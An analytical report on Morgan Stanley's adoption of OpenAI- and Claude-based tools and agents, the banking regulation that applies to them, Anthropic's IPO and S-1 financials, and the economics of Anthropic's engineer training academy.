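In March 2023 Morgan Stanley became the first wealth manager to form a strategic partnership with OpenAI. Six months later it gave its advisers a chatbot, AI @ Morgan Stanley Assistant, according to InvestmentNews' *Morgan Stanley's Open AI-powered solution for advisors has expanded* (2024). If a client asks about European utilities, an adviser can ask the assistant and get an answer drawn from the bank's own research. OpenAI credits the assistant's success to the bank's thorough testing of whether the answers were reliable and consistent enough for advisers.

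OpenAI also reports that over 98% of adviser teams actively use the assistant. That figure dates back to at least June 2024, and it counts teams, so a team might qualify even if only one member uses the assistant. In 2026 roughly 98% of all employees had access to at least one generative AI tool, according to American Banker's *Morgan Stanley's Tech Chief Used AI to Crack a Major Coding Problem*, but that figure doesn't measure how many used one.

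The bank added a note-taking tool called Debrief in June 2024. After a video meeting, the adviser receives an email with a link to AI-written notes, corrects them, and clicks to create follow-up tasks and draft a summary email, which the adviser then sends to the client. Celent, a research firm that gives awards for wealth management technology, puts the average saving at 30 minutes per one-hour meeting.

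The best-known estimate is that Debrief saves 500,000 hours a year. HR Grapevine (2024) calculated this by multiplying the bank's roughly one million Zoom calls a year by the half hour that one adviser in the pilot reported saving per call. This assumes that advisers use Debrief on every call and save as much time on a ten-minute call as on a long one. If they used it on half the calls and saved 20 minutes each time, the total would be about 167,000 hours, which is still a large saving for a note-taking tool.

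In October 2024, Morgan Stanley introduced AskResearchGPT, an assistant for its investment bank, according to the Swiss business school IMD. In July 2025, it opened the advisers' assistant and Debrief to other wealth management staff, according to InvestmentNews' *Wirehouse rolls out AI tools throughout its wealth management division* (2025).

### Rewriting old code with DevGen.AI

Morgan Stanley's engineers built DevGen.AI, also on OpenAI's GPT models, and introduced it in January 2025. It describes in plain English what programs in older languages such as Perl do, and developers use the descriptions to rewrite the programs in modern languages such as Python. The tool processed nine million lines of code and saved 280,000 hours in its first five months, according to Entrepreneur, which cited a Wall Street Journal interview with Mike Pizzi, the bank's head of technology and operations. That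 averages less than an hour a week for each of the bank's 15,000 developers at the time, though the savings probably went mostly to the teams with the oldest code.

By February 2026 the total was roughly 16 million lines. If both figures count the same thing, the tool's pace had fallen from 1.8 million lines a month to about 0.8 million. But they may not be comparable, because Pizzi's first figure was for code the tool had "worked through", which could mean only that it had written a description, while American Banker's is for code the bank had modernised. Newer models can also do part of the translation themselves, so the later lines may have needed less human work.

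Pizzi expects AI to help the bank's roughly 16,000 developers produce more rather than reduce their number. He told American Banker that many important projects "just didn't quite clear the bar" when software took longer to write. In Bloomberg Tax's *Morgan Stanley’s Tech Boss Says AI Coding Has ‘Profound’ Impact* (2025), he said engineers were spending more time on complex work such as code review. A resident's project could easily be one that the bank would previously have passed over.

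### Agents that open accounts and move money

In 2026 the bank began giving agents work that its support staff used to do by hand. Celent's *AI-Powered Workflow for Service and Operations* (2026) describes a platform on which agents help sign up clients, maintain accounts, answer service requests and move money. A "branch operations" agent is to handle tasks such as changing the beneficiary on an account, according to Newsquawk's *Morgan Stanley (MS) expects the rollout and refinement of advanced “Agentic AI”*. Mistakes in this work are more serious than mistakes in meeting notes, because an adviser can correct a bad summary before sending it, but the bank may not recover a payment sent to the wrong account.

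The bank is also preparing a "team member" agent that clients can talk to at any hour. Newsquawk reports that the first features, which look up information, are live, and that payments will come next. But Saurack's *Compliance Insights for Broker-Dealers in the Age of AI* cites a July Reuters report that tests with clients would begin later in the summer. Perhaps only staff could use the features at first.

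In June, Morgan Stanley opened the platforms that manage employees' company shares to outside AI agents, according to *Morgan Stanley opens workplace wealth platform to AI agents* (Ramesh, 2026). An employee's own assistant, whichever company made it, could presumably look up when some shares become available to sell.

Vince Lumia, who runs client segments in the wealth division, has acknowledged that AI could one day be the main source of advice for moderately wealthy clients (Shaw, 2026, *Morgan Stanley's Vince Lumia*). He also thinks AI may let advisers take on three times as many clients. Debrief alone would not make that possible, because an adviser who has five one-hour meetings a day and saves half an hour on each has time for only one or two more.

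Public accounts of these agents do not identify the models behind them. Given the bank's history, OpenAI's models are the most likely for at least some of the work, but the agents are newer than the partnership, and the bank could have chosen other models for them.

### What the bank does with Claude

The earliest public sign of Claude at Morgan Stanley came in April 2026, when the bank was testing Claude Mythos, a powerful model Anthropic had given to a small number of organisations. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos as US Urges* (2026) cited unnamed people on the testing and said American officials were encouraging banks to use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems. WatersTechnology's *Morgan Stanley participating in Anthropic’s Claude Mythos testing* also reported the testing. Evident's *Much ado about Mythos* quoted remarks by Ted Pick, the chief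 executive, who said banks needed to "get our gloves up" against the risks such models bring, but that AI's benefits should not be dismissed.

Security testing is a narrow use, and a bank might do it with a model it didn't plan to build on. An undated job advert for an *Agentic AI Engineer* suggests a broader interest. In it, Morgan Stanley asks for experience with Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, OpenAI's Agents SDK or equivalent tools for building agents. Because the bank accepts equivalents, the advert is clearer evidence that it values experience with Claude than that it uses Claude.

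In November Anthropic said that the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 all use Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026). Morgan Stanley is almost certainly one of them, but "use" could mean anything from a few programmers with Claude Code to a system that thousands of staff rely on. Barclays runs 120,000 client emails a day through Claude, but nothing as specific is public about Morgan Stanley.

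Morgan Stanley's residents have plenty of plausible projects to choose from. In May Anthropic released ten agents for common financial work, such as preparing pitchbooks (the presentations bankers use to win business) and reviewing valuations, according to Axios' *Anthropic deepens its ties to Wall Street* (2026). Goldman Sachs, a close competitor, had announced in February that it was building agents with Anthropic for trading, transaction accounting and signing up clients. Morgan Stanley could adapt one of Anthropic's ten agents or try Claude on work that its OpenAI systems do not cover.

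The bank was also recruiting for this kind of work before the Academy existed. Morgan Stanley's *Forward-Deployed AI Engineering Specialist* (2026), an advert posted in May, seeks developers with at least six years' experience who will work with teams across the bank to build tools that "go beyond prototypes". These forward deployed engineers serve their own colleagues. For them, the residency is a way to add knowledge of Claude to a job the bank had already designed.

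OpenAI's long head start did not prevent any of this. Its models run the assistant and DevGen.AI, but the bank owns the research documents, the old code and the advisers' questions, and can use them with another supplier's model. DevGen.AI makes this easier, because a plain-English description of a Perl program is as useful to Claude as to GPT. OpenAI need not lose the bank as a result, since the bank can build a new agent on Claude without changing the assistant. The suppliers compete hardest for the next project, and a few engineers who know Claude well give Anthropic a better chance of winning it than if everyone at the bank had learned on GPT.

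### How a bank keeps several models in use

Banks that use several models often put an internal program, usually called a gateway, between their applications and the model suppliers. Morgan Stanley has not published its design, but in a typical one, an application such as the advisers' assistant would send its question to the gateway instead of directly to OpenAI. The gateway checks who is asking, removes data that must not leave the bank, chooses a model, records the exchange and returns the answer. To change models, an engineer edits the gateway's settings and makes few or no changes to the assistant's code.

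The bank also needs its own tests, like the earlier comparison on old loan files but using questions from real advisers and approved answers. Morgan Stanley has most of what it needs for this. It tested the assistant's answers carefully from the start, and it has an isolated sandbox where teams try new models before connecting them to live systems.

A rough calculation shows how much a gateway helps. The bank uses generative AI for hundreds of purposes, so suppose it has 300 applications and wants to move them all to another supplier. These figures are invented:

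| Work needed to change supplier | Without a gateway | With a gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnecting the applications | 300 × 5 days = 1,500 days | 20 days, once |
| Testing each application again | 300 × 2 days = 600 days | 300 × 2 days = 600 days |
| Total | 2,100 engineer-days | 620 engineer-days |

The gateway removes about 70% of the work, and nearly all of what remains is testing.

Agents are harder than chatbots to move to another vendor. A chatbot sends the model a question and receives an answer, but an agent may make 50 calls to the model and the bank's systems before it finishes a task. If an engineer builds the agent with the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's software manages those calls and remains in place even if the bank changes the model behind the gateway. The bank can limit this dependence by keeping the connections to its own systems separate from the agent, so that a replacement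 agent could reuse them.

Price and quality are the usual reasons for having a second model, but location can matter too. In June JPMorganChase stopped its Hong Kong staff from using Claude, after Goldman Sachs made a similar move in April (Crosman, 2026, *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude*). A bank with a gateway can send requests from Hong Kong to another model instead of switching its tools off there, as it would have to if it had built everything directly on Claude.

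### What American supervisors ask of banks

American banks have mostly had to apply broader guidance to AI, whereas Australia's regulator has written to banks specifically about it. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, two of the main bank supervisors, published guidance on the harm a bank can suffer when a model is wrong or staff misuse it. They asked banks to check that a model's design is sound, compare its results with what actually happens, and have people independent of its builders look for faults. They also wanted banks to have a contingency plan in case an outside supplier stopped supporting a model they had bought.

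In 2023 the same two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued joint guidance on outside suppliers. It covers the whole relationship, from vetting a supplier before signing a contract to ending the arrangement, and leaves the bank responsible for the supplier's work. Supervisors revise such guidance, so a bank launching an agent in late 2026 has to confirm which parts still apply.

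The 2011 guidance is hard to apply to agents. It defined a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. An agent that changes the beneficiary on an account produces no estimate, so a bank could argue that the definition does not cover it. Skipping the tests on those grounds would be unwise, because a wrong change loses the customer money whether or not the agent counts as a model. The supplier guidance is easier to apply, because a bank that runs an agent on Claude or GPT clearly depends on an outside company.

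It is also difficult for a bank to check that the design is sound when the model belongs to another company, because it cannot inspect Claude line by line as it can its own credit model. Cao (2026), in *Anthropic cracks Claude's black box open. Banks may benefit*, suggests that Anthropic's research into how Claude processes information could help banks with interpretability and governance. Until such research can reliably explain individual decisions, a bank has to rely mainly on testing what the agent does and limiting what it can access.

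Officials began paying more attention to the suppliers themselves in 2026. In late April the Treasury called together the heads of the largest American banks to discuss Mythos, and the Treasury Secretary urged caution with Anthropic's recent releases, according to SoftwareReviews' *Anthropic’s “The Briefing”*. The Federal Reserve and several foreign authorities then issued their own guidance. Only weeks earlier, officials had encouraged banks to try the model. The two messages are compatible because a model that helps a bank find weaknesses in its software could also help thieves find them.

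The advisers' agents also fall under securities rules. Saurack, writing for firms that trade securities on clients' behalf, says the regulatory framework is struggling and cites a June KPMG survey in which 51% of banks were already piloting agents.

### The bank's role in Anthropic's share sale

Morgan Stanley also helped Anthropic sell its shares to the public. The bank was in early talks about a listing in the spring of 2026, according to Yahoo Finance's *Anthropic Eyes October IPO in Race With OpenAI*. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists it second, after Goldman Sachs. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) named the two banks as lead book-running managers, who organise a share sale and collect investors' orders.

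Chittum (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO nets Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley $113 million apiece*, reported that each bank agreed to underwrite 20.5% of the $81.3 billion offering and earned $113 million. The banks later used their option to buy 147 million more shares, which made the offering 15% larger. If Morgan Stanley's fee grew in proportion, it came to about $130 million, more than Anthropic has committed to the entire Academy.

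Anthropic was therefore training Morgan Stanley's engineers while paying its bankers. Large banks often buy from companies whose shares they sell, and there is no evidence that either arrangement depended on the other. Goldman Sachs had the same role and fee but was not among the eight companies Anthropic named in the first cohorts. An underwriting fee also depends on the money raised, so it does not rise if Morgan Stanley's engineers use Claude more.

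The overlap still gives the bank a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, and it has a similar reason with OpenAI, which may want help with a share sale of its own. An engineer choosing a model for the branch operations agent should not have to think about either relationship. The bank's own tests also help here, because a record of how each model did on the same tasks makes it easier to show that the choice was technical.

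The agent for clients could raise a more delicate problem, because someone will eventually ask it whether to buy Anthropic's shares. If the agent runs on Claude, the answer will come from Anthropic's own product, through a bank that was paid to sell the shares. A sensible engineer would have the agent disclose both facts and pass the question to a human adviser.

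## How Anthropic sells Claude to enterprises

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before Morgan Stanley could help sell its shares to the public. It filed its S-1, the registration statement that American law requires for such a sale, on 26 October 2026, and a week later filed an amendment with results for July to September. The two documents give the first detailed public account of who buys Claude, how they buy it and what Anthropic owes for the computers that run it.

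### Revenue and customers

Anthropic began commercial sales in 2023. The table combines annual figures from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) with the latest quarter's figures from the amendment.

| Period | Revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | |
| 2024 | $386 million | 9.4 times 2023 |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | 11.9 times 2024 |
| January to March 2026 | $4.731 billion | more than all of 2025 |
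| April to June 2026 | $11.555 billion | up 144% on the previous quarter |
| July to September 2026 | $16.956 billion | up 47% on the previous quarter |

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) drew attention to the last two rows. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz blames the slowdown partly on quality, writing that users disliked several versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's Astra impressed people. If he is right, customers moved some of their work to a competitor within months.

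Anthropic's losses have little to do with selling Claude. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, of which $94 billion was an accounting charge on financing agreements. The operating loss, which excludes that charge, was about $1.3 billion.

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprise customers who pay by usage. The rest came from subscriptions. Businesses' total share is probably above 80%, because small companies can also buy monthly seats for their staff.

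A fairly small number of customers account for most of Anthropic's revenue. By the end of September, more than 11,900 had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. More than 1,900 had spent over $1 million, and about 250 over $10 million. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, puts the 11,900 customers' spending at $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. That averages about $2.2 million each, compared with roughly $230 each for some 40 million smaller customers.

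Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue between January and September, an average of nearly $1.7 billion each. Anthropic has still become less dependent on individual buyers. Its two largest customers each accounted for 12% of revenue in 2025, but no customer has passed 10% in 2026, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). The eight companies named in the Academy's first cohorts are unlikely to be among the five, because even Accenture, the largest of the consultancies, would have had to spend about 3% of its revenue on Claude to reach that average.

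Most of the growth has come from existing customers. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that a group of customers that spent $100,000 a year ago would spend about $900,000 now. Total third-quarter revenue was 12.3 times that of a year earlier, so if Anthropic measures retention over similar periods, customers from a year ago supply nearly three quarters of today's revenue.

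Anthropic may have to give up some revenue from customers who break its usage policy or commercial terms. It estimated that these customers contributed 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

### How customers pay

Anthropic mainly charges customers by how much they use its models rather than charging a fixed fee. It bills separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes, and its more capable models cost more.

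A hypothetical agent that reviews a manufacturer's supplier contracts shows how the charges add up. For each contract, the agent calls the model 12 times to find the company's rules, compare clauses and check its own draft. Each call sends the contract and the agent's notes again, about 25,000 tokens, and gets 500 tokens back. One contract takes about 300,000 input tokens and 6,000 output tokens. These volumes are invented, but the prices are the ones Sacra lists.

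| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | One contract | 50,000 contracts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $0.66 | $33,000 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $1.32 | $66,000 |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $3.30 | $165,000 |

The choice of model changes the bill fivefold. An engineer can also halve the bill by getting the same result with six calls. Prompt caching, a discount on text the model has recently read, would save a lot because each call repeats the contract. Anthropic also charges less for work that can wait. Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs the agent on Anthropic's systems, adds $0.08 for each hour an agent is active. At six minutes a contract, that comes to only $400 a year.

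Claude costs employers much less for office staff. The Claude Enterprise plan charges a monthly fee per person, starting at $20, plus usage. Users who do not write code average less than $75 a month, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). The contract agent running on Fable would bring in more revenue than 180 of those users combined.

Prices are also falling. According to Anthropic's filing, a task costs 40% less on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5. A customer who gets that saving has to run 67% more tasks to spend as much as before. Lower prices and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, as Nolan reported, but greater use added far more.

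### Direct sales, cloud providers and consultancies

Many companies buy Claude through a cloud provider instead of directly from Anthropic. A bank that already runs its systems on Amazon's cloud can add Claude to an existing agreement, so its purchasing staff don't have to arrange a new one. Amazon collects the payment, keeps a share and passes the rest to Anthropic.

Sales through Amazon and Google grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 47% in 2025, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese article by 龙 based on Reuters' reading of a confidential draft of the filing. McEachran puts cloud providers' share at 48% for the first nine months of 2026, a figure that may include Microsoft.

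Selling Claude through Amazon and Google is expensive. In 2025 Anthropic paid them about $351 million, or 16 cents for every dollar of sales they handled. At the same rate, it would pay them about $2.6 billion for the first nine months of 2026, about 26 times the Academy's total budget.

The cloud route also makes Anthropic's revenue hard to compare with OpenAI's. When a customer buys through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full payment as revenue and the provider's share as a marketing cost. OpenAI has counted only its own share of sales through Microsoft, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. American accounting rules allow both methods.

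Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, rent it computers, sell its models and develop competing models. Anthropic acknowledged in the draft that these roles could create conflicts of interest. The cloud providers can see Anthropic's prices and terms, and that knowledge could affect how much computing power they give it or how hard they promote Claude. Their shares probably give them few votes, because Anthropic created a non-voting class of stock held mainly by "strategic business partners".

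Consultancies usually influence a sale without making it. If Deloitte recommends Claude and its client buys it through Google, the sale presumably counts as cloud revenue, so the 48% may include many sales that the partners influenced. Software companies also sell Claude. Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data, has a $200 million, multi-year agreement with Anthropic that includes joint selling.

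Anthropic could not deploy Claude for all its large customers with its own staff. It had about 5,300 employees in mid-2026, including the researchers who build the models. Assigning a full-time engineer to each of the 1,900 customers that spent more than $1 million a year would have taken 36% of its employees.

### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Kahn and Sebastian Herrera report in Fortune that Anthropic orders computing capacity years ahead and must pay for much of it even if no one uses it, while many of its customers can cut their use of Claude or leave with little or no notice.

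The amended filing puts Anthropic's commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It is the best source because it is the most recent and counts leases that have yet to begin. Kahn's total of up to $750 billion and Mowshowitz's of roughly $800 billion are lower because they are based on the October version. Rijo's figure of at least $269 billion covers only Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

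About $69.8 billion of Anthropic's obligations falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and the company expects to incur about half the total before 2031. Around $213.8 billion belongs to agreements that can still be ended or that depend on conditions, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), so Anthropic may never have to pay some of it. The remaining $682 billion or so is firmer.

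At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, about a fifth of what it owed on its own commitments for the next year. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* quotes an analyst who called the company's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". For example, a bank with a working Claude agent will probably keep using it next month, but often has no contract that requires it to.

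The table compares the $69.8 billion with three possible levels of revenue over the same 12 months. It leaves out wages and every other cost.

| Revenue over 12 months | Amount | Left after the commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 20% below the third quarter's pace | $54.3 billion | −$15.5 billion |
| The third quarter's pace | $67.8 billion | −$2.0 billion |
| 47% above the third quarter's pace | $99.7 billion | $29.9 billion |

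Anthropic could survive a bad year. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit before its share sale. The sale raised another $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The later years are more demanding, because Anthropic's commitments average roughly $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, about 70% more than its annualized third-quarter revenue.

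Investors are also counting on growth. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the opening price on the first day of trading briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. That is about 30 times a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace.

Ordering less computing power in advance would also be risky, because Anthropic might have to buy more later at higher prices. In the third quarter, it spent $5 billion on computing under short-term agreements, which cost it much more than long-term ones. This was the main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Long contracts are a reasonable choice for a company that expects demand to keep growing, but they leave it with a large bill if the demand does not arrive.

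Anthropic has tried to narrow the gap by offering lower token prices to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years. Contracted revenue rose 28% in the third quarter, from $10.8 billion to $13.8 billion, but total revenue grew faster, by 47%.

### Programmes with similar names

Anthropic has several ways of teaching outsiders to use and deploy Claude, and their names are easy to confuse.

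| Programme | Who takes part | What it involves | What participants get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Partner Network | Firms that sell, build or advise on Claude | Training, technical support and joint marketing | Partner status, in tiers |
| Basecamp | Individuals | A short immersive course | Experience with the Applied AI engineers' curriculum |
| Claude Academy | Anyone who wants to learn to use AI | Online courses and tutorials | Course badges |
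| Claude Frontier Academy's FDE Residency | Senior engineers nominated by employers | Four days of class and a test, then a 12-week project | The Frontier Deployed Engineer badge |

Anthropic promised $100 million for its partner network when it launched the network in March 2026, and $100 million for the Frontier Academy residency in October. CRN's *Anthropic Takes Step Toward IPO Amid Channel Development* also links the first sum to a new certification programme. The two promises total $200 million for training and partner support, assuming Anthropic does not count any spending twice.

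Of the older programmes, Basecamp is the most like the residency. About 4,000 people have completed it, which shows that Anthropic can teach thousands of people in a short course, but supervising 10,000 people through projects at their own companies is a much larger job.

Claude Academy serves a wider public. Anthropic's introductory post described lessons based on how it trains its own new employees, including some that apply to any company's models. Learners practise deciding which tasks to give to AI and which to keep. One principle is to "verify in proportion to the stakes", and another lesson covers how to tell clients that AI helped with the work. Deloitte's Australian staff failed on both points, so Claude Academy would have suited the people who completed those footnotes better than the residency.

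The boundary between the two academies is not entirely clear. Corfield counts online courses as part of the Frontier Academy, which would make Claude Academy part of it too. Someone who had only spent an afternoon on online tutorials could then truthfully claim to have trained at Claude Frontier Academy. An employer who wants a residency graduate can avoid this confusion by asking for the FDE badge by name.

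### Counting certificates

Anthropic's published certification figures grew quickly between June and October 2026, but they do not form a single series. Millward reported all of them.

| Month | Figure | What it counts | Organisations | Average per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 10,000 | Certified consultants | not given | |
| July | 36,000 | Certified consultants | 1,300 | 28 |
| August | about 75,000 | Certified consultants | nearly 2,000 | about 38 |
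| August | about 85,000 | Certificates | nearly 2,000 | about 43 |
| October | more than 175,000 | Certificates | 46,000 | about 4 |

The first three rows count people and the last two count certificates, so June's 10,000 and October's 175,000 are not directly comparable. In August there were about 1.13 certificates for each certified consultant.

The October total also includes customers' staff, so it covers more than 20 times as many organisations as the August total. The average fell from about 43 certificates per organisation to about four, as one would expect if Anthropic had added tens of thousands of companies where only one or two people had passed an exam.

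If Anthropic still had about 2,000 partners in October, the other 44,000 companies must have held at least one certificate each, which leaves at most about 131,000 of the 175,000 for the partners. The partners probably held fewer, since some of the other companies must have had more than one.

The figures from June to August are more comparable, and they show that the number of certified consultants grew seven and a half times in two months. Some of that growth reflects the partner network's rules. Bain's top-tier status requires 1,000 certified practitioners, so consultancies have a reason to certify staff even if they have no Claude projects for them.

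### Anthropic's own services company

Anthropic announced its services company with Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and other investors two months after launching the partner network. The new company is meant for businesses that cannot afford a large consultancy.

The services company hardly competes with Accenture for the smallest of these clients. For example, a distributor might handle 100,000 invoices a year at $4 of staff time each. A Claude agent that halves the work would save it $200,000 a year, less about $12,000 for tokens. The distributor would need more than three years to recover the invented $600,000 fee from the Accenture example, so it would probably not buy. If the services company had already built the same agent for several similar clients, it might need only three people for four weeks. At the same weekly rate, that would cost $120,000, which the distributor would recover in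 about eight months.

The two firms do compete for larger clients. A company with ten times as many invoices could justify either fee and would ask both for a price.

Partners can respond by taking their business elsewhere. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra. A consultancy that lost work to Anthropic's deployment business could likewise recommend another model. But switching to OpenAI would give it little independence, because OpenAI also has a deployment business.

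### What OpenAI and Google offer

OpenAI has counterparts to most of these programmes. Its Frontier Alliance resembles Anthropic's partner network, and its Deployment Company resembles Anthropic's services company. The main difference is who owns the deployment businesses. McKinsey and Bain have stakes in OpenAI's, whereas the best-known investors in Anthropic's are financial firms.

OpenAI's certification plans are also much broader than the residency. In September 2025 it set a goal of certifying 10 million Americans by 2030, a thousand times the Academy's target. The certificates start with basic use of AI at work, so the two targets cover very different levels of skill. OpenAI also has something closer to Anthropic's partner certification for consultants, since Capgemini promised a team of OpenAI-certified staff when it joined the alliance.

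Google's plan to help train up to 1,000 Accenture engineers most closely resembles the residency, but it is a tenth of the size and is part of an agreement with one consultancy. The Academy takes engineers from several consultancies and from customers.

Most parts of the Academy have precedents, although Anthropic describes it as the first of its kind from an AI company. Microsoft and Amazon certified other companies' staff long before Anthropic existed. Since 2023, Palantir has run bootcamps in which customers spend up to five days building on its AI platform with their own data. Palantir also sells itself as an AI company, so Anthropic can't claim to be the first such company to give customers hands-on training with real work.

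The combination of a practical exam, a supervised project at work and a second assessment is harder to match. Palantir's bootcamps last days and serve largely to persuade customers to buy. OpenAI's certificates do not require leading a project for 12 weeks, and Google's training has no well-known badge that an engineer earns by putting a system into production. Anthropic's claim is therefore reasonable if it means that no other developer of leading models had offered customers and partners a course with all three parts.

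## Why Anthropic trains engineers it does not employ

Anthropic is paying to train engineers at companies that also work with its competitors. The table compares the five consultancies and two banks, and its last column is an inference from their businesses.

| Company | Main role | Other AI suppliers | What a trained engineer could bring Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Builder | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI | Claude systems at several clients a year |
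| Deloitte | Adviser and builder | Google, OpenAI | Client projects, and better use of Claude by Deloitte's own staff |
| Capgemini | Builder | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI | Projects that might otherwise go to another model |
| McKinsey | Adviser that also builds | OpenAI, Google, AWS | A place in a client's plans before it picks a supplier |
| Bain | Adviser that also builds | OpenAI, Google, Palantir | Access to companies that private equity firms own |
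| Commonwealth Bank | User | OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS | A working example to show other banks |
| Morgan Stanley | User | OpenAI | New agents at a bank that built its best-known tools on GPT |

All seven firms have other suppliers. Six have agreements with OpenAI, and Deloitte has used models from both OpenAI and Google. The consultancies and banks differ mainly in how many companies one engineer can reach. A consultant can bring Claude to several clients in a year, while a bank's engineer builds for a single employer but will probably look after the system for longer.

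Anthropic says it created the Academy because there is a shortage of skilled people. It may also want more trials to become finished systems, because those use Claude far more. Engineers who know Claude well could make it harder for their employers to stop using it, and a common standard could prevent failures that damage Anthropic's reputation. Anthropic could easily have all four reasons, but the evidence for some is much better than for others.

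### A shortage of engineers

If the shortage is real, employers should be competing for these engineers even while they cut other jobs, and Anthropic should be hiring them as well as training them. Both are happening. The Draup figures that Kanchwala cites show strong demand for these engineers at five consulting firms whose total job postings were falling. Northeast Herald's *Anthropic launches $100M Claude Partner Network to accelerate enterprise AI adoption* reports that when Anthropic launched the network in March, it planned to make its partner-facing team five times larger, with new staff including engineers to help partners with live deals.

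Hiring all 10,000 engineers would cost Anthropic $2.8 billion a year, 28 times the Academy's entire budget, if each cost $282,000, as in the Commonwealth Bank example. It would also nearly triple Anthropic's workforce. Anthropic could pay for this out of its current revenue, but it would become a different kind of company. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) puts annual revenue per employee at over $6.6 million, up from $1.4 million a year earlier, and investors would dislike a sharp fall in that figure.

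The shortage explains the banks' places in the first cohorts fairly well. Morgan Stanley was already advertising for forward deployed engineers, and Commonwealth Bank has sent only 20 of its more than 10,000 technologists. The shortage also fits Bain, which has about 1,500 specialists. It explains Accenture's place less well, because Accenture has more than 85,000 AI and data specialists and already employs engineers who do this job.

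The admission rules are a bigger problem for Anthropic's stated reason. The residency admits senior engineers who already build with language models, so it adds hardly anyone to their number. It can relieve a shortage of engineers who know Claude well, but it can do little about a shortage of good senior engineers, who take years of ordinary work to develop.

Better models could also end the shortage before the Academy reaches its target. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to build AI that improves AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If it succeeds, Claude may be able to do much of a deployed engineer's job by the end of 2027.

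That is a serious objection to the number 10,000, but a weaker one to training engineers at all. Suppose an engineer spends seven weeks of a 12-week project building and testing, and the other five getting access to data, agreeing on what the agent may do and satisfying the security staff. If Claude cuts the seven weeks to one, the project takes six weeks and the engineer can lead twice as many projects. The other five weeks are still spent dealing with colleagues, some of whom have good reasons to say no. A better model can prepare the paperwork, but a bank will still want a person to be responsible for the system.

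Employers would then need half as many engineers for the same number of projects. Whether they would start more projects is anyone's guess.

### Who pays for training, and why

Millward quotes Corfield as calling the skills gap "a market problem" rather than a partner or customer problem. But that does not explain why Anthropic should pay for the training, since universities, employers or the engineers themselves could also pay.

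*Human Capital* (1964), by the economist Gary Becker, gives the standard account of who pays for training. Becker distinguished general training, which makes a worker more productive at many companies, from specific training, which does so only at the company that provides it. An employer that pays for general training may lose the worker to a competitor that offers a higher salary. Becker therefore expected workers to pay for it themselves, usually by accepting lower wages while they learn. Employers have more reason to share the cost of specific training, because no competitor will pay extra for it.

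Skill with Claude is general training for Accenture, since Deloitte and Morgan Stanley would value it too. It is closer to specific training for Anthropic, because it is worth most at companies that buy Claude. If an engineer moves from Accenture to Morgan Stanley, Accenture loses the skill but Anthropic may not lose any revenue. Becker's reasoning extends to suppliers, though he was not writing about them. Employers tend to spend too little on skills that competitors can hire away, and a supplier that benefits wherever the engineer works has a reason to fund the rest.

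Employers still pay most of the cost of the residency, about $46,000 in salary for each engineer. *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* (Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, 1999) showed why an employer might pay for training even in general skills. If a worker's output rises by more than her pay, the employer keeps the difference. For example, if an engineer's new skills earned a bank $30,000 a year and raised her salary by only $10,000, the bank would keep $20,000 a year and recover the $46,000 in a little over two years.

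Training an engineer works best for her employer when other employers cannot easily see what she has learned. The Academy's badge shows them, so the bank is in an awkward position even though the engineer benefits.

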